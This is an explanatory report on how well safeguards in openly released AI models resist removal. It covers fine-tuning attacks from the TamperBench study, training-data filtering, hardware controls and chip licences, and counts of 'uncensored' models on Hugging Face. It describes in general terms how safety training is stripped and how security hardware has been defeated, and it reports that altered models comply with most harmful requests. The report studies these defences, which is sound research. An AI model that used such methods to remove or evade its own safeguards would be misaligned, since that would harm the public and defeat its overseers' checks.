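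They tested 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, five of which were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a special defence. Each model faced nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmless training data, to imitate an owner who accidentally weakens the safeguards while adapting the model to his own task. The other seven were deliberate attacks. For every pairing of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, and the researchers kept the most damaging one. This addresses the main fault Qi and colleagues had found, that a defence could look strong because its testers had chosen poor settings for the attack.

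Hossain and colleagues measured safety with a harm score from 0 to 1, which reflects how readily, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. They measured ability separately, with an exam of 560 general questions. They counted an attack only if the model's exam result fell by no more than a tenth.

The limit matters because tampering can severely damage a model's abilities. Without it, the program raised the harm score of one model with 8 billion weights as high as it could, and the model's exam result dropped from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with every request but may be of little practical use to a poisoner. Researchers looking only at the harm score would have counted this as a complete success for the attacker.

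All 21 models had at least one serious weakness. The worst attack produced a harm score above 0.74 in all of them, and between 0.86 and 0.90 in the models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence. In a smaller trial, larger models were no safer. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 under one attack, compared with 0.83 for a related model with 8 billion.

Only two of the five special defences helped. TAR did best against deliberate tampering, lowering the worst harm score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on the exam, compared with 0.45 for the same model without it. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Few people would download a model that performs so much worse when an unprotected one is free.

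A defence called CRL, which trains a model to process harmful and harmless requests in clearly different ways, did best against accidental damage to safeguards. It lowered the average harm score after training on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, with no visible loss of ability. It made almost no difference against deliberate attacks, where the worst score was 0.87.

Both accident figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary owner, because the program searched for the settings that did the most harm. An owner who fine-tunes his household robot to recognise his crockery isn't trying to make it dangerous, and he will usually stop once it has learned the cups. Still, the result means that fine-tuning can weaken a module in the weights without anyone intending it, so an owner who has adapted his robot should test the module again.

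The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models, which gave them 21 more protected models to attack. The results were similar. TAR lowered the average harm score after deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences made the Llama models much less useful, cutting their exam results from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet the average harm score after tampering was still at least 0.70.

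Some of the defences had been designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. With its settings tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Neither of the two defences in this comparison kept the score below 0.82 on any model against the full-strength attack. Defences of this kind may therefore be worthwhile when the concern is a little harmful data in an otherwise harmless dataset, but they don't stop someone who sets out to remove them.

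Most of the models tested in TamperBench were small by current standards. All the defences were meant to preserve refusals, so the results don't show how well a lack of dangerous knowledge would withstand tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining need not stop easier kinds of interference.

Few developers publish tests like these. When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks on it before release. Nobody can recall a model after release, so a bad result can change the decision to release it only if the tests are done beforehand.

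### Combining safety and ability in one score

With two measures for each model, it can be hard to say which of two defences is better. One proposal is to multiply them at every stage of an attack:

Score(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t).

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and t is how far the tampering has gone, for instance in steps. Because the score is a product, a defence can't do well by making the model useless, or by leaving it capable and dangerous. To judge the whole attack, one plots the score against t and takes the area under the curve. Dividing by the length of the attack, T, gives an average:

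Average = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt.

Suppose a model starts with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.6, so its score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. By the end of the attack, its safety has fallen to 0.3 but its capability is unchanged, so its score is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the score falls in a straight line, its average over the attack is halfway between the two, at 0.36.

The area reflects how long the safeguard lasted, which a single test after the attack would miss. But it also hides important differences. A second model might stay at 0.54 for the first half of the attack and then drop at once to 0.18, which also averages 0.36. An owner who does a little harmless fine-tuning would be much better off with the second model, because he would stop before the drop. A determined attacker would not care which model he had, since both end up the same.

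The score behaves more strangely if the attack ruins the model. Suppose the first model's capability had also collapsed, to 0.1. Its final score would be 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and with a straight-line fall the average would be about 0.29 instead of 0.36. The score is worse even though the attacker is left with a nearly useless model, which is a good outcome for everyone else. The product falls with any loss of capability, whether it harms honest users before an attack or hinders an attacker afterwards.

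The TamperBench figures for TAR show how much a model's ranking can depend on the formula used to combine safety and capability. If safety is 1 minus the worst harm score, capability is the exam result before tampering, and the two are multiplied, the unprotected model scores 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.054 and the TAR model 0.24 × 0.18 = 0.043. TAR doubles safety but scores lower because it cuts capability by more than half. Someone who mainly fears an epidemic might still reasonably prefer the TAR model, so it seems better to publish the two measures separately and let readers decide how to weigh them.

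### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If a model only hides the dangerous things it has learned, a developer could try not to teach it those things in the first place. Language models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies what happens when developers remove the dangerous material from that collection before training.

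Developers filter the documents in several stages to remove those related to biological threats, then train the model on the rest. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

The resulting models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside testers have found that the best defences added after pretraining withstand several hundred. The difference makes sense because an attacker has to teach the subject to a model that never saw the material. A model like TAR's still contains the knowledge, so the attacker only has to uncover it, and even unrelated text can help with that.

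The figure comes from the researchers who built the filter, one of whom, Kyle O'Brien, also co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues. The TAR team's figure also looked good until outsiders repeated the tests. Thousands of steps may not be much of an obstacle either, because Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main difficulty would then be finding suitable training material, and nobody has established how hard that is. The number of steps is therefore a weaker measure of security than it seems. A thousand steps may be a comfortable margin for a robot's owner who wants to avoid accidents, but a terrorist group could easily afford them.

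A filtered model can also regain access to the knowledge without any tampering. *Deep Ignorance* found that its filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats effectively when the prompt contained the relevant information, as a textbook or scientific paper might supply it. Filtering did not remove the model's ability to use information it was given. Many AI systems can now search the web, so the person running the model may not have to find the information themselves.

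It is unclear how much this weakens the defence in practice. Human experts are better than laypeople at searching for answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge might search in the wrong places or miss errors in a source. Casper and colleagues find this plausible but know of no test of it in large models. They add that one existing unlearning technique stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but someone with the model could undo it by tampering. They know of no safeguard that both prevents the use of supplied information and resists tampering.

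Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it builds durable safeguards when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering from the training data. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Results also depend on the details, since one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data had little effect. Such attempts are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much they removed.

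Computer security is as difficult for this kind of filtering as it is for classifiers, because a model that had never read about security flaws couldn't help fix them. OpenAI could give some users of GPT-6 Astra fuller access than others, but filtering applies equally to everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Filtering training data can protect against harm that takes rare expertise, such as making a biological weapon, but not against most of what could go wrong with the household robot. To lock a child in the cellar or serve tea with the wrong pills in it, the robot needs to know only about ordinary things like doors, keys, cups and pill bottles. No developer could leave these out of the training data and still have a useful robot. To prevent such harm, a module in the weights has to rely on restraint, the kind of safeguard that did so badly in TamperBench.

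Even for rare expertise, filtering may become harder as models improve. Language models can sometimes infer facts that no single document states, so a capable one might work out part of a forbidden subject from harmless texts. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this happens in realistic conditions and whether larger models will need more thorough filtering. Developers may learn that a filter was too weak only after a long and expensive training run, and they might then have to start again.

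Some researchers have tried giving models false beliefs about dangerous procedures instead of leaving them ignorant. Someone with the model's weights who got past the refusals would then receive instructions that didn't work. So far the false beliefs don't carry over reliably to new situations, and planting one can disturb related knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. The same person could also give the model a correct textbook to counter the false beliefs.

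## The record of safety and security hardware

Software alone can undo a safeguard in a model's weights. Hardware is harder to alter, and engineers have decades of experience with separate protective parts in factories, phones and games consoles. How well these parts have worked depends largely on who wanted to defeat them and what those people stood to gain.

### Safety controllers in industrial robots

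An industrial robot's arm can kill someone, and the program that directs it may contain mistakes. Manufacturers therefore add a safety-rated controller that works whatever the program does. It measures a few physical quantities, such as the arm's speed, the force it exerts or its distance from the nearest person, and stops the arm if one of them passes a limit. The international standard ISO 10218 lists the protective functions that an industrial robot needs, and ISO 13849 grades how reliably the controls perform them.

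Suppose a worker walks towards a moving arm at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that designers usually assume. The sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. Meanwhile the arm is also moving towards the worker. It covers 0.1 metres before the brakes engage and 0.2 metres afterwards. The controller therefore has to act while the two are still at least

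1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres

apart, plus a margin for sensor errors. It doesn't need to know what the arm is making or why the worker is there. This is what keeps it small enough to verify, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

ISO 13849 has five performance levels, from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for robots, allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the protective function unable to work when somebody needs it. If 1,000 robots each run for 8,000 hours a year at that upper limit, the expected number is

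1,000 × 8,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8 dangerous failures a year.

Most of these faults would hurt nobody, because a fault can injure someone only if they are in the robot arm's way before anyone notices it. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. That is a low number for a country that had more than 200,000 industrial robots by the end of the period, though fences and training are part of the reason.

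The failure rate covers chance faults, such as a worn relay or a broken wire. Designers guard against these by duplicating parts, since two independent channels rarely fail together. But an attacker who finds a flaw both channels share can disable both at once, in every robot of that model. The failure rate can't be used to predict how soon someone will find such a flaw.

In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were of a type certified as highly reliable. The attackers' software, which investigators named Triton, could have reprogrammed the controllers to ignore dangerous conditions. Instead, the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down, which led staff to discover the intrusion. Stopping by default limited the damage, but the plant was also lucky that the attackers made a mistake.

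### Secure enclaves in phones

A secure enclave is a small processor, separate from a phone's main processor, that keeps encryption keys and checks the passcode. Apple introduced its version with the iPhone 5s in 2013. The enclave is meant to keep out someone who has the phone but not the passcode, usually a thief or the police.

Apple designed the passcode calculation so that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds. At that speed, anyone could try all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. The enclave prevents this by imposing longer and longer delays after wrong guesses, and the owner can set the phone to erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Ten guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit code.

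The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank in Washington, calls Apple's enclave highly reliable and says it helps to deter theft by letting only legitimate operating systems run. There is some evidence of deterrence. In September 2013, Apple added a lock that makes a stolen iPhone useless without the owner's password. Over the following year, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, according to officials there. Thieves have little reason to take a phone they can't resell, though other things may have contributed to the decline.

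The iPhone's protection has sometimes failed. In 2018 a company called Grayshift was selling police a device that could recover passcodes from many iPhones, for $15,000 and up. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of iPhones released between 2011 and 2017. Apple could not repair it in phones already sold because the code was a permanent part of the chip. The flaw didn't reveal the passcode by itself, though. An attacker also needed the phone in hand, so each successful attack exposed one person's data.

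Enclaves also have an advantage over safeguards in open-weight models because the phone's owner wants the protection to work. The owner installs updates and reports the phone if it is stolen, while someone who downloads a model to misuse it will do neither.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the police a way to listen. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it. The government was to keep a copy of every chip's key, split between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury so that neither could listen alone. With each call the chip sent a block of data that would let the police identify the chip and recover the key for that call. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless this block passed a check.

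The opponent was the customer, who had the chip and might not want the government to listen in. The check value had only 16 bits, so a random block had one chance in 65,536 of passing. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could get a false block accepted in about 42 minutes on average with the prototype he tested. The user then had strong encryption, and the block was useless to the police. At the same speed, defeating a 32-bit check value would have taken about five years.

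Blaze's result became public 14 months after the announcement. It did little damage, because few people outside government bought the chip. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed the scheme after pollsters described it to them. Foreign customers had no reason to buy telephones that the US government could tap, and criminals could already use free encryption programs instead. A longer check value would have fixed the flaw Blaze found, but it wouldn't have given anyone a reason to buy a Clipper telephone. The government had given up on the chip by 1996.

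### Copy protection on discs and consoles

Film studios and games companies have defended their products against their own customers for much longer. The customer has the disc and the player, can work on them in private, and gains something by breaking the protection.

| Protection | On sale from | Defeated in public | What failure cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | 1996 | 1999 | Free software could copy almost any film disc, and the studios couldn't change the scheme without making existing players useless |
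| BD+ on Blu-ray discs | 2007 | 2008 | Commercial programs could copy the discs, and the studios had to keep issuing updates |
| Xbox | 2001 | 2002 | Owners of altered consoles could play copied games |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 2010 | Owners could run unapproved software, and Sony could not fully repair consoles already sold |
| Xbox One | 2013 | No widespread piracy in its first ten years | Little |

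Predictions were poor. In 2007 Richard Doherty, an industry analyst, said that BD+ would probably hold for ten years. It lasted less than one.

The Xbox One is the exception. In a 2019 talk, Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained that the company assumed owners would attack the hardware and aimed to make an attack cost more per console than about ten games, or $600. Microsoft also let hobbyists run their own programs on the console in a special mode, so people who only wanted to tinker didn't need to break the protection. Sony, by contrast, withdrew the option to run Linux on the PlayStation 3 in April 2010, and by the end of that year hackers had defeated the console's security. The hackers said the two events were connected.

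A film is harder to protect than a console. Once one person has removed a film's encryption, anyone can copy the result and play it without a special player. Games pirates have to alter every console, and the maker can refuse to let altered ones play online. Encrypted model weights are like the film, since a single successful theft produces a copy that runs on any suitable computer. A control on the chip that runs the model is more like the console, because attackers have to defeat it on each chip they want to use, unless they find a flaw that software can exploit on all of them.

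### Operating licences for AI chips

Data-centre chips are a tempting place for such controls because few companies can make them. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for CNAS (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers propose that an AI chip should need an operating licence. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The maker gives each chip a secret key and builds in a way to check a regulator's digital signature.
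2. The regulator, or a company acting for it, issues a signed licence for that chip. The licence covers a limited period or a limited amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature and runs until the licence is used up.
4. The holder applies for a new licence. If the chip has gone missing or the holder has broken the rules, the regulator refuses and the chip stops working.

A smuggled chip could run for up to a month on a 30-day licence, but for at most a day on a daily one. With daily licences, however, a two-day failure of the licensing service would also stop every legitimate data centre. The all-clear signal in Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's shutdown scheme has the same drawback.

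Some of this hardware already exists. Nvidia's training chips contain secure cryptographic modules, according to Fist (2024), and in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and a start-up called Mithril Security showed how an Intel processor's security module could restrict who can run a model. CNAS (2024) suggests starting with firmware, the software stored in the chip itself, for chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. The defences should then depend on whether the surroundings are minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. In an openly adversarial setting, the holder may take the chip apart in a laboratory. Axios notes that existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attacks.

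Aarne and his co-authors expected the more demanding mechanisms to take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to reach enough of the world's chips. Even if work had started when the report came out in January 2024, the mechanisms would not be widespread until sometime between mid-2029 and 2032.

Later designs would let the chip enforce more than one kind of rule. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, for AI chips. A guarantee processor beside each chip could make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see the main advantage in agreements between states. Two governments that don't trust each other might each accept a limit on training if the other's chips could prove compliance. The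 idea is close to provably compliant hardware and, like it, depends on nobody being able to access the processor's secrets.

*How to not build AGI*, an essay from Keep the Future Human by an advocate of strict limits, describes some of the rules that chips might enforce. One would allow each chip to connect only to other chips on a list, which would cap the size of a cluster. Another would set a maximum speed at which a model can run. These rules all concern quantities that a chip can measure. A chip can count calculations, but it can't easily detect whether they belong to a vaccine project or a weapons project.

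### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is the closest technology in use to these designs. It is meant to hide a cloud customer's data from the company that owns the computer. The processor encrypts what it stores in memory and signs an attestation, a statement of which software it is running, which the customer can check before sending anything secret.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they obtained signing keys from processors with Intel's current protections. They could then forge attestations, including ones that made an AI job appear to be running under Nvidia's confidential computing when it had no such protection. The same autumn, a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium used a device that cost about $50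 to defeat the memory protection of Intel and AMD processors that use an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable if the computer is in a guarded building and the customer mainly fears hackers, but it doesn't help a regulator whose licence must still restrict the chip when smugglers have it. FlexHEGs are supposed to have a tamper-resistant enclosure, which ordinary server processors lack, so the attacks don't prove that a purpose-built chip would fail. But there is little reason to expect such a chip to do better than the PlayStation 3 until laboratories have attacked it for some years.

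Designers of security modules for AI chips could still learn from the Xbox One. A design that forces attackers to work on each chip separately may discourage smuggling even if every chip can be broken. Suppose a smuggler has 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. If one attack that costs $10 million to develop unlocks them all, it adds about 3% to his costs, which he will hardly notice. If he has to spend $10,000 in a laboratory on each chip, his costs rise by a third. Such a design would not deter a government that wants the chips at any price.

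### Chip-security bills in the United States

US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have got round them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to the L.A. Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any.

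Congress has been working on a response since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill now contains the Chip Security Act and two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One of the related measures would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the other would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

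None of this was law in early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had also come to support them. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

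The Chip Security Act is much more modest than an operating licence. Bill Huizenga, one of its sponsors, offered a version for the House defence bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported data-centre chips have some mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted them. On-site audits or regular statements from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for would qualify. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any physical change to the hardware for location checks.

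A location check by software is another option. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the network may just be busy. The check also requires the chip's key to stay secret, because anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

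A computer still in its box can't respond. Huang testified that customers often leave the machines boxed for weeks or months before installing them, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company Megaspeed after getting the impression that it didn't want inspectors to see all the boxes. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. Inspections would help, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" ones. A smuggler who knows the date can have the right number of machines in place. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until four years after the bill passes.

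The chip industry thinks the bill goes too far. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman in Townhall, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It compares the bill to a 1998 law that put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles, which led foreign manufacturers to design satellites without American parts. The comparison is partly fair, because a buyer who dislikes location checks can look elsewhere. The Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But a check that only reports a chip's location gives an honest buyer much less reason to switch suppliers than a licence that could turn the chip off.

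The government and Nvidia have acted without the bill. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, as Lau and colleagues report. Location checks cannot stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country over the internet, but a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November addresses such rentals. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement is legal rather than built into the chips, and it relies on data centre operators to know who their customers are.

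### What chip controls leave uncovered

Huizenga's version applies to chips when someone exports them or transfers them to a new holder abroad. It exempts chips in the United States, and a chip already in a foreign data centre would not need a mechanism as long as it stayed with the same holder. Developers could send older chips a firmware update, but a smuggler would not install it. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips that predate the law would make up only an eighth of it after three years. But they could still do everything they can do today, including running any dangerous model that already fits on them.

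A licensing system also creates a new danger, because whoever holds the signing keys can shut down other people's computers. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* warns that such a switch would attract hackers and that repressive governments could use it against projects they dislike. Hackers have breached companies that guard secrets for many customers. In 2011, for example, attackers stole data about the login tokens that the security company RSA supplied to other firms, and RSA's parent company spent $66 million dealing with the breach.

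One remedy is to divide the power, as the Clipper scheme did between two agencies. If n bodies each hold a key and a licence needs signatures from k of them, a thief has to steal k keys to forge a licence, and n − k + 1 bodies have to refuse in order to block one. With five bodies and a threshold of three, forging a licence takes three stolen keys and blocking one takes three refusals. Raising the threshold to five makes forgery harder but lets any single body switch off everybody's chips by refusing to sign. The bodies also need to be independent. Both of Clipper's agencies belonged to the same administration, so dividing the keys between them did not reassure people who distrusted that administration.

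Foreign buyers have the most reason to worry. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden means of tracking or disabling them. Nvidia denied it, and its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement opposing built-in kill switches and citing the Clipper chip as a warning. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that position, but it is probably right that many countries would refuse to depend on chips that the US government could turn off. Control by an international body might be more acceptable, if governments could agree on one.

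These controls do not cover small models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so running it at a useful speed takes data-centre hardware. At the same precision, a model with 8 billion weights needs only 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Huizenga's version exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and extending it to every laptop and games console would mean policing hundreds of millions of devices. *How to not build AGI* concedes that limits on computing power will also become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper, and that better algorithms may make those limits irrelevant. The household robot's computer would also be exempt. Its owner could run an altered model on it without a licence, and the only hardware still protecting his family would be the controller that limits the arm's speed and force.

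## What happened to openly released models

The robot's owner wouldn't have to alter a model himself, because thousands of altered ones are free to download. Most are on Hugging Face, the main place where developers publish open weights. Several teams have tried to count the altered models.

### How many altered models there are

The latest count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company's researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that people use to advertise models without safeguards, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. An AI classifier sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. Most of the rest were either models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed (3,471) or compressed copies of such models (8,164), which need less memory and so run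 on ordinary computers.

Until October 2025, people published about 89 newly altered models a month. A program that automates the alterations came into use that November, and the monthly figure rose to about 338. The number of accounts that had published at least one altered model rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, also searched by keyword. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, thought keywords would miss too much because many publishers describe their models badly or not at all. They instead traced which models came from which others and what data people had used to retrain them. A model is probably unguarded if it descends from an unguarded one or was trained on harmful material. A report by the American radio network NPR, republished as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never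 say 'no'* (2026), gives a further figure for one popular technique, which had produced only about 600 models in 2024.

| Source | Data up to | How it identified models | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords, then an AI classifier | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies | Not counted |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Hugging Face listings for one technique | Over 6,000 | Not given |
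| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Links to known unguarded models and data | 11,598 | About 179 million |

The two download totals differ by a factor of four, mainly because Lin and colleagues also counted models that never had safeguards. The most popular model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is an original release with nearly 20 million downloads, and their top ten models account for almost half their total. Sokhansanj's figure is therefore the better guide to demand for altered models, although his keywords included "roleplay", which must have brought in some models that nobody had altered for safety reasons. His total also leaves out 837 models with no download data.

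Altered models had 43 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million that a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had at the time. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models between November 2023 and March 2026, so altered models had roughly 1.4% as many. The periods don't match exactly, but most people who download open models evidently don't seek out altered ones.

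Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. However, *Open Models, Open Risks* (2026) tested modified versions of image-generating models and found that many were still fairly safe. Some looked harmless from their descriptions but produced unsafe pictures when tested, and a keyword search would miss these.

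The evidence on how soon altered copies appear is mostly indirect. Sokhansanj found that the number of new altered models jumped after major releases such as Llama 2 in July 2023, which suggests that people are prepared to alter new models as soon as they come out. In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a researcher published a version with much of its safety training undone. Altering a model can take minutes, according to NPR, so any delay depends mainly on whether somebody wants to do it.

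### What the counts miss

All these studies count only public listings, so they miss altered models that were never published. People who alter a model for their own use have no reason to publish it, and criminals have good reason to keep theirs private. 10a Labs also left out other hosting sites, including the Chinese site ModelScope, and nobody checked its classifier's decisions by hand. The download figures don't give the number of users, because someone who rents a new computer each day may download the same model every time, and one download can supply a whole office.

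Actual harm is even harder to measure, because the models run on private computers and nobody else sees the requests. NPR found only anecdotes. In one, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a skyscraper. In another, somebody on a crime forum wanted help with scam calls, and another user recommended a program that removes safeguards. Nobody can tell how much help either person got.

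10a Labs also looked for software built on unguarded models. It found 1,643 such programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were intended for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The largest group, at 37%, was general chatbots. These figures are evidence that some people remove safeguards with harmful intent and not only out of curiosity. They don't measure actual harm, since an explicitly malicious program may never have hurt anyone, and an altered model may have done serious harm without appearing on GitHub.

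### Why release can't be undone

A model's weights are ordinary computer files. Once somebody has downloaded them, they work without an internet connection or any contact with the developer. The developer can't update or disable that copy, and usually doesn't know where it is.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take the weights down, but other people already had copies and kept sharing them.

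Altered models spread in the same way. According to 10a Labs, people repackage each original an average of 2.4 times, usually under a different account. One account's 192 models had about 1,800 repackaged copies, while models from other accounts had about two each. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the unguarded models on Hugging Face had also reached at least one of five other platforms. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies remain. One of the largest distributors, with 936 compressed models, disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies of these models still circulate, but doesn't say how many.

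Takedowns may still put off some casual users, because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies and software developers mostly use whichever unguarded model is easiest to install. They would do little to stop someone who has already saved a copy or is willing to search for an hour.

If a single copy of a model is enough to cause a disaster, a recall would have to be almost perfect to prevent it. Suppose 3 million people have a model and the developer persuades 99.9% of them to delete it. Three thousand people would still have it, and they would probably be the ones most likely to misuse it.

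A provider can withdraw a hosted model without persuading anyone, by shutting it down, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The provider loses that power only if a copy of the weights gets out.

### The gap between open and hosted models

The further open models lag behind closed ones, the more time the safeguards on hosted models can provide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of capability. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that it had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated it at three months.

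The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has measured the gap for hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports on two Chinese models:

- On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.
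- On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older than itself that had not been among the best hackers even when it was new.

AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, which slightly understates how far behind V4-Pro was. It had measured six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind on hacking. It is too early to say whether the gap is narrowing or widening overall.

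Other estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months for general ability, and Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, gives roughly three to seven months for the period since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Interconnects warns that such comparisons are incomplete because they run every model in a simple standard set-up, without the software that developers train their models to work with.

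A safeguard that exists only on hosted models therefore keeps a given capability out of the wrong hands for about

gap + time until somebody publishes an unguarded copy.

If the second term is days or weeks, the gap makes up nearly all of the total. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and by June anyone could download GLM-5.2 and get similar results on AISI's short hacking tasks. However good the safeguards on Opus 4.6 were, they limited access to that level of skill for about four months. The second term may even be zero. AISI's testers found that the safeguards on both Chinese models hardly hindered them, so a hacker might not need an altered copy.

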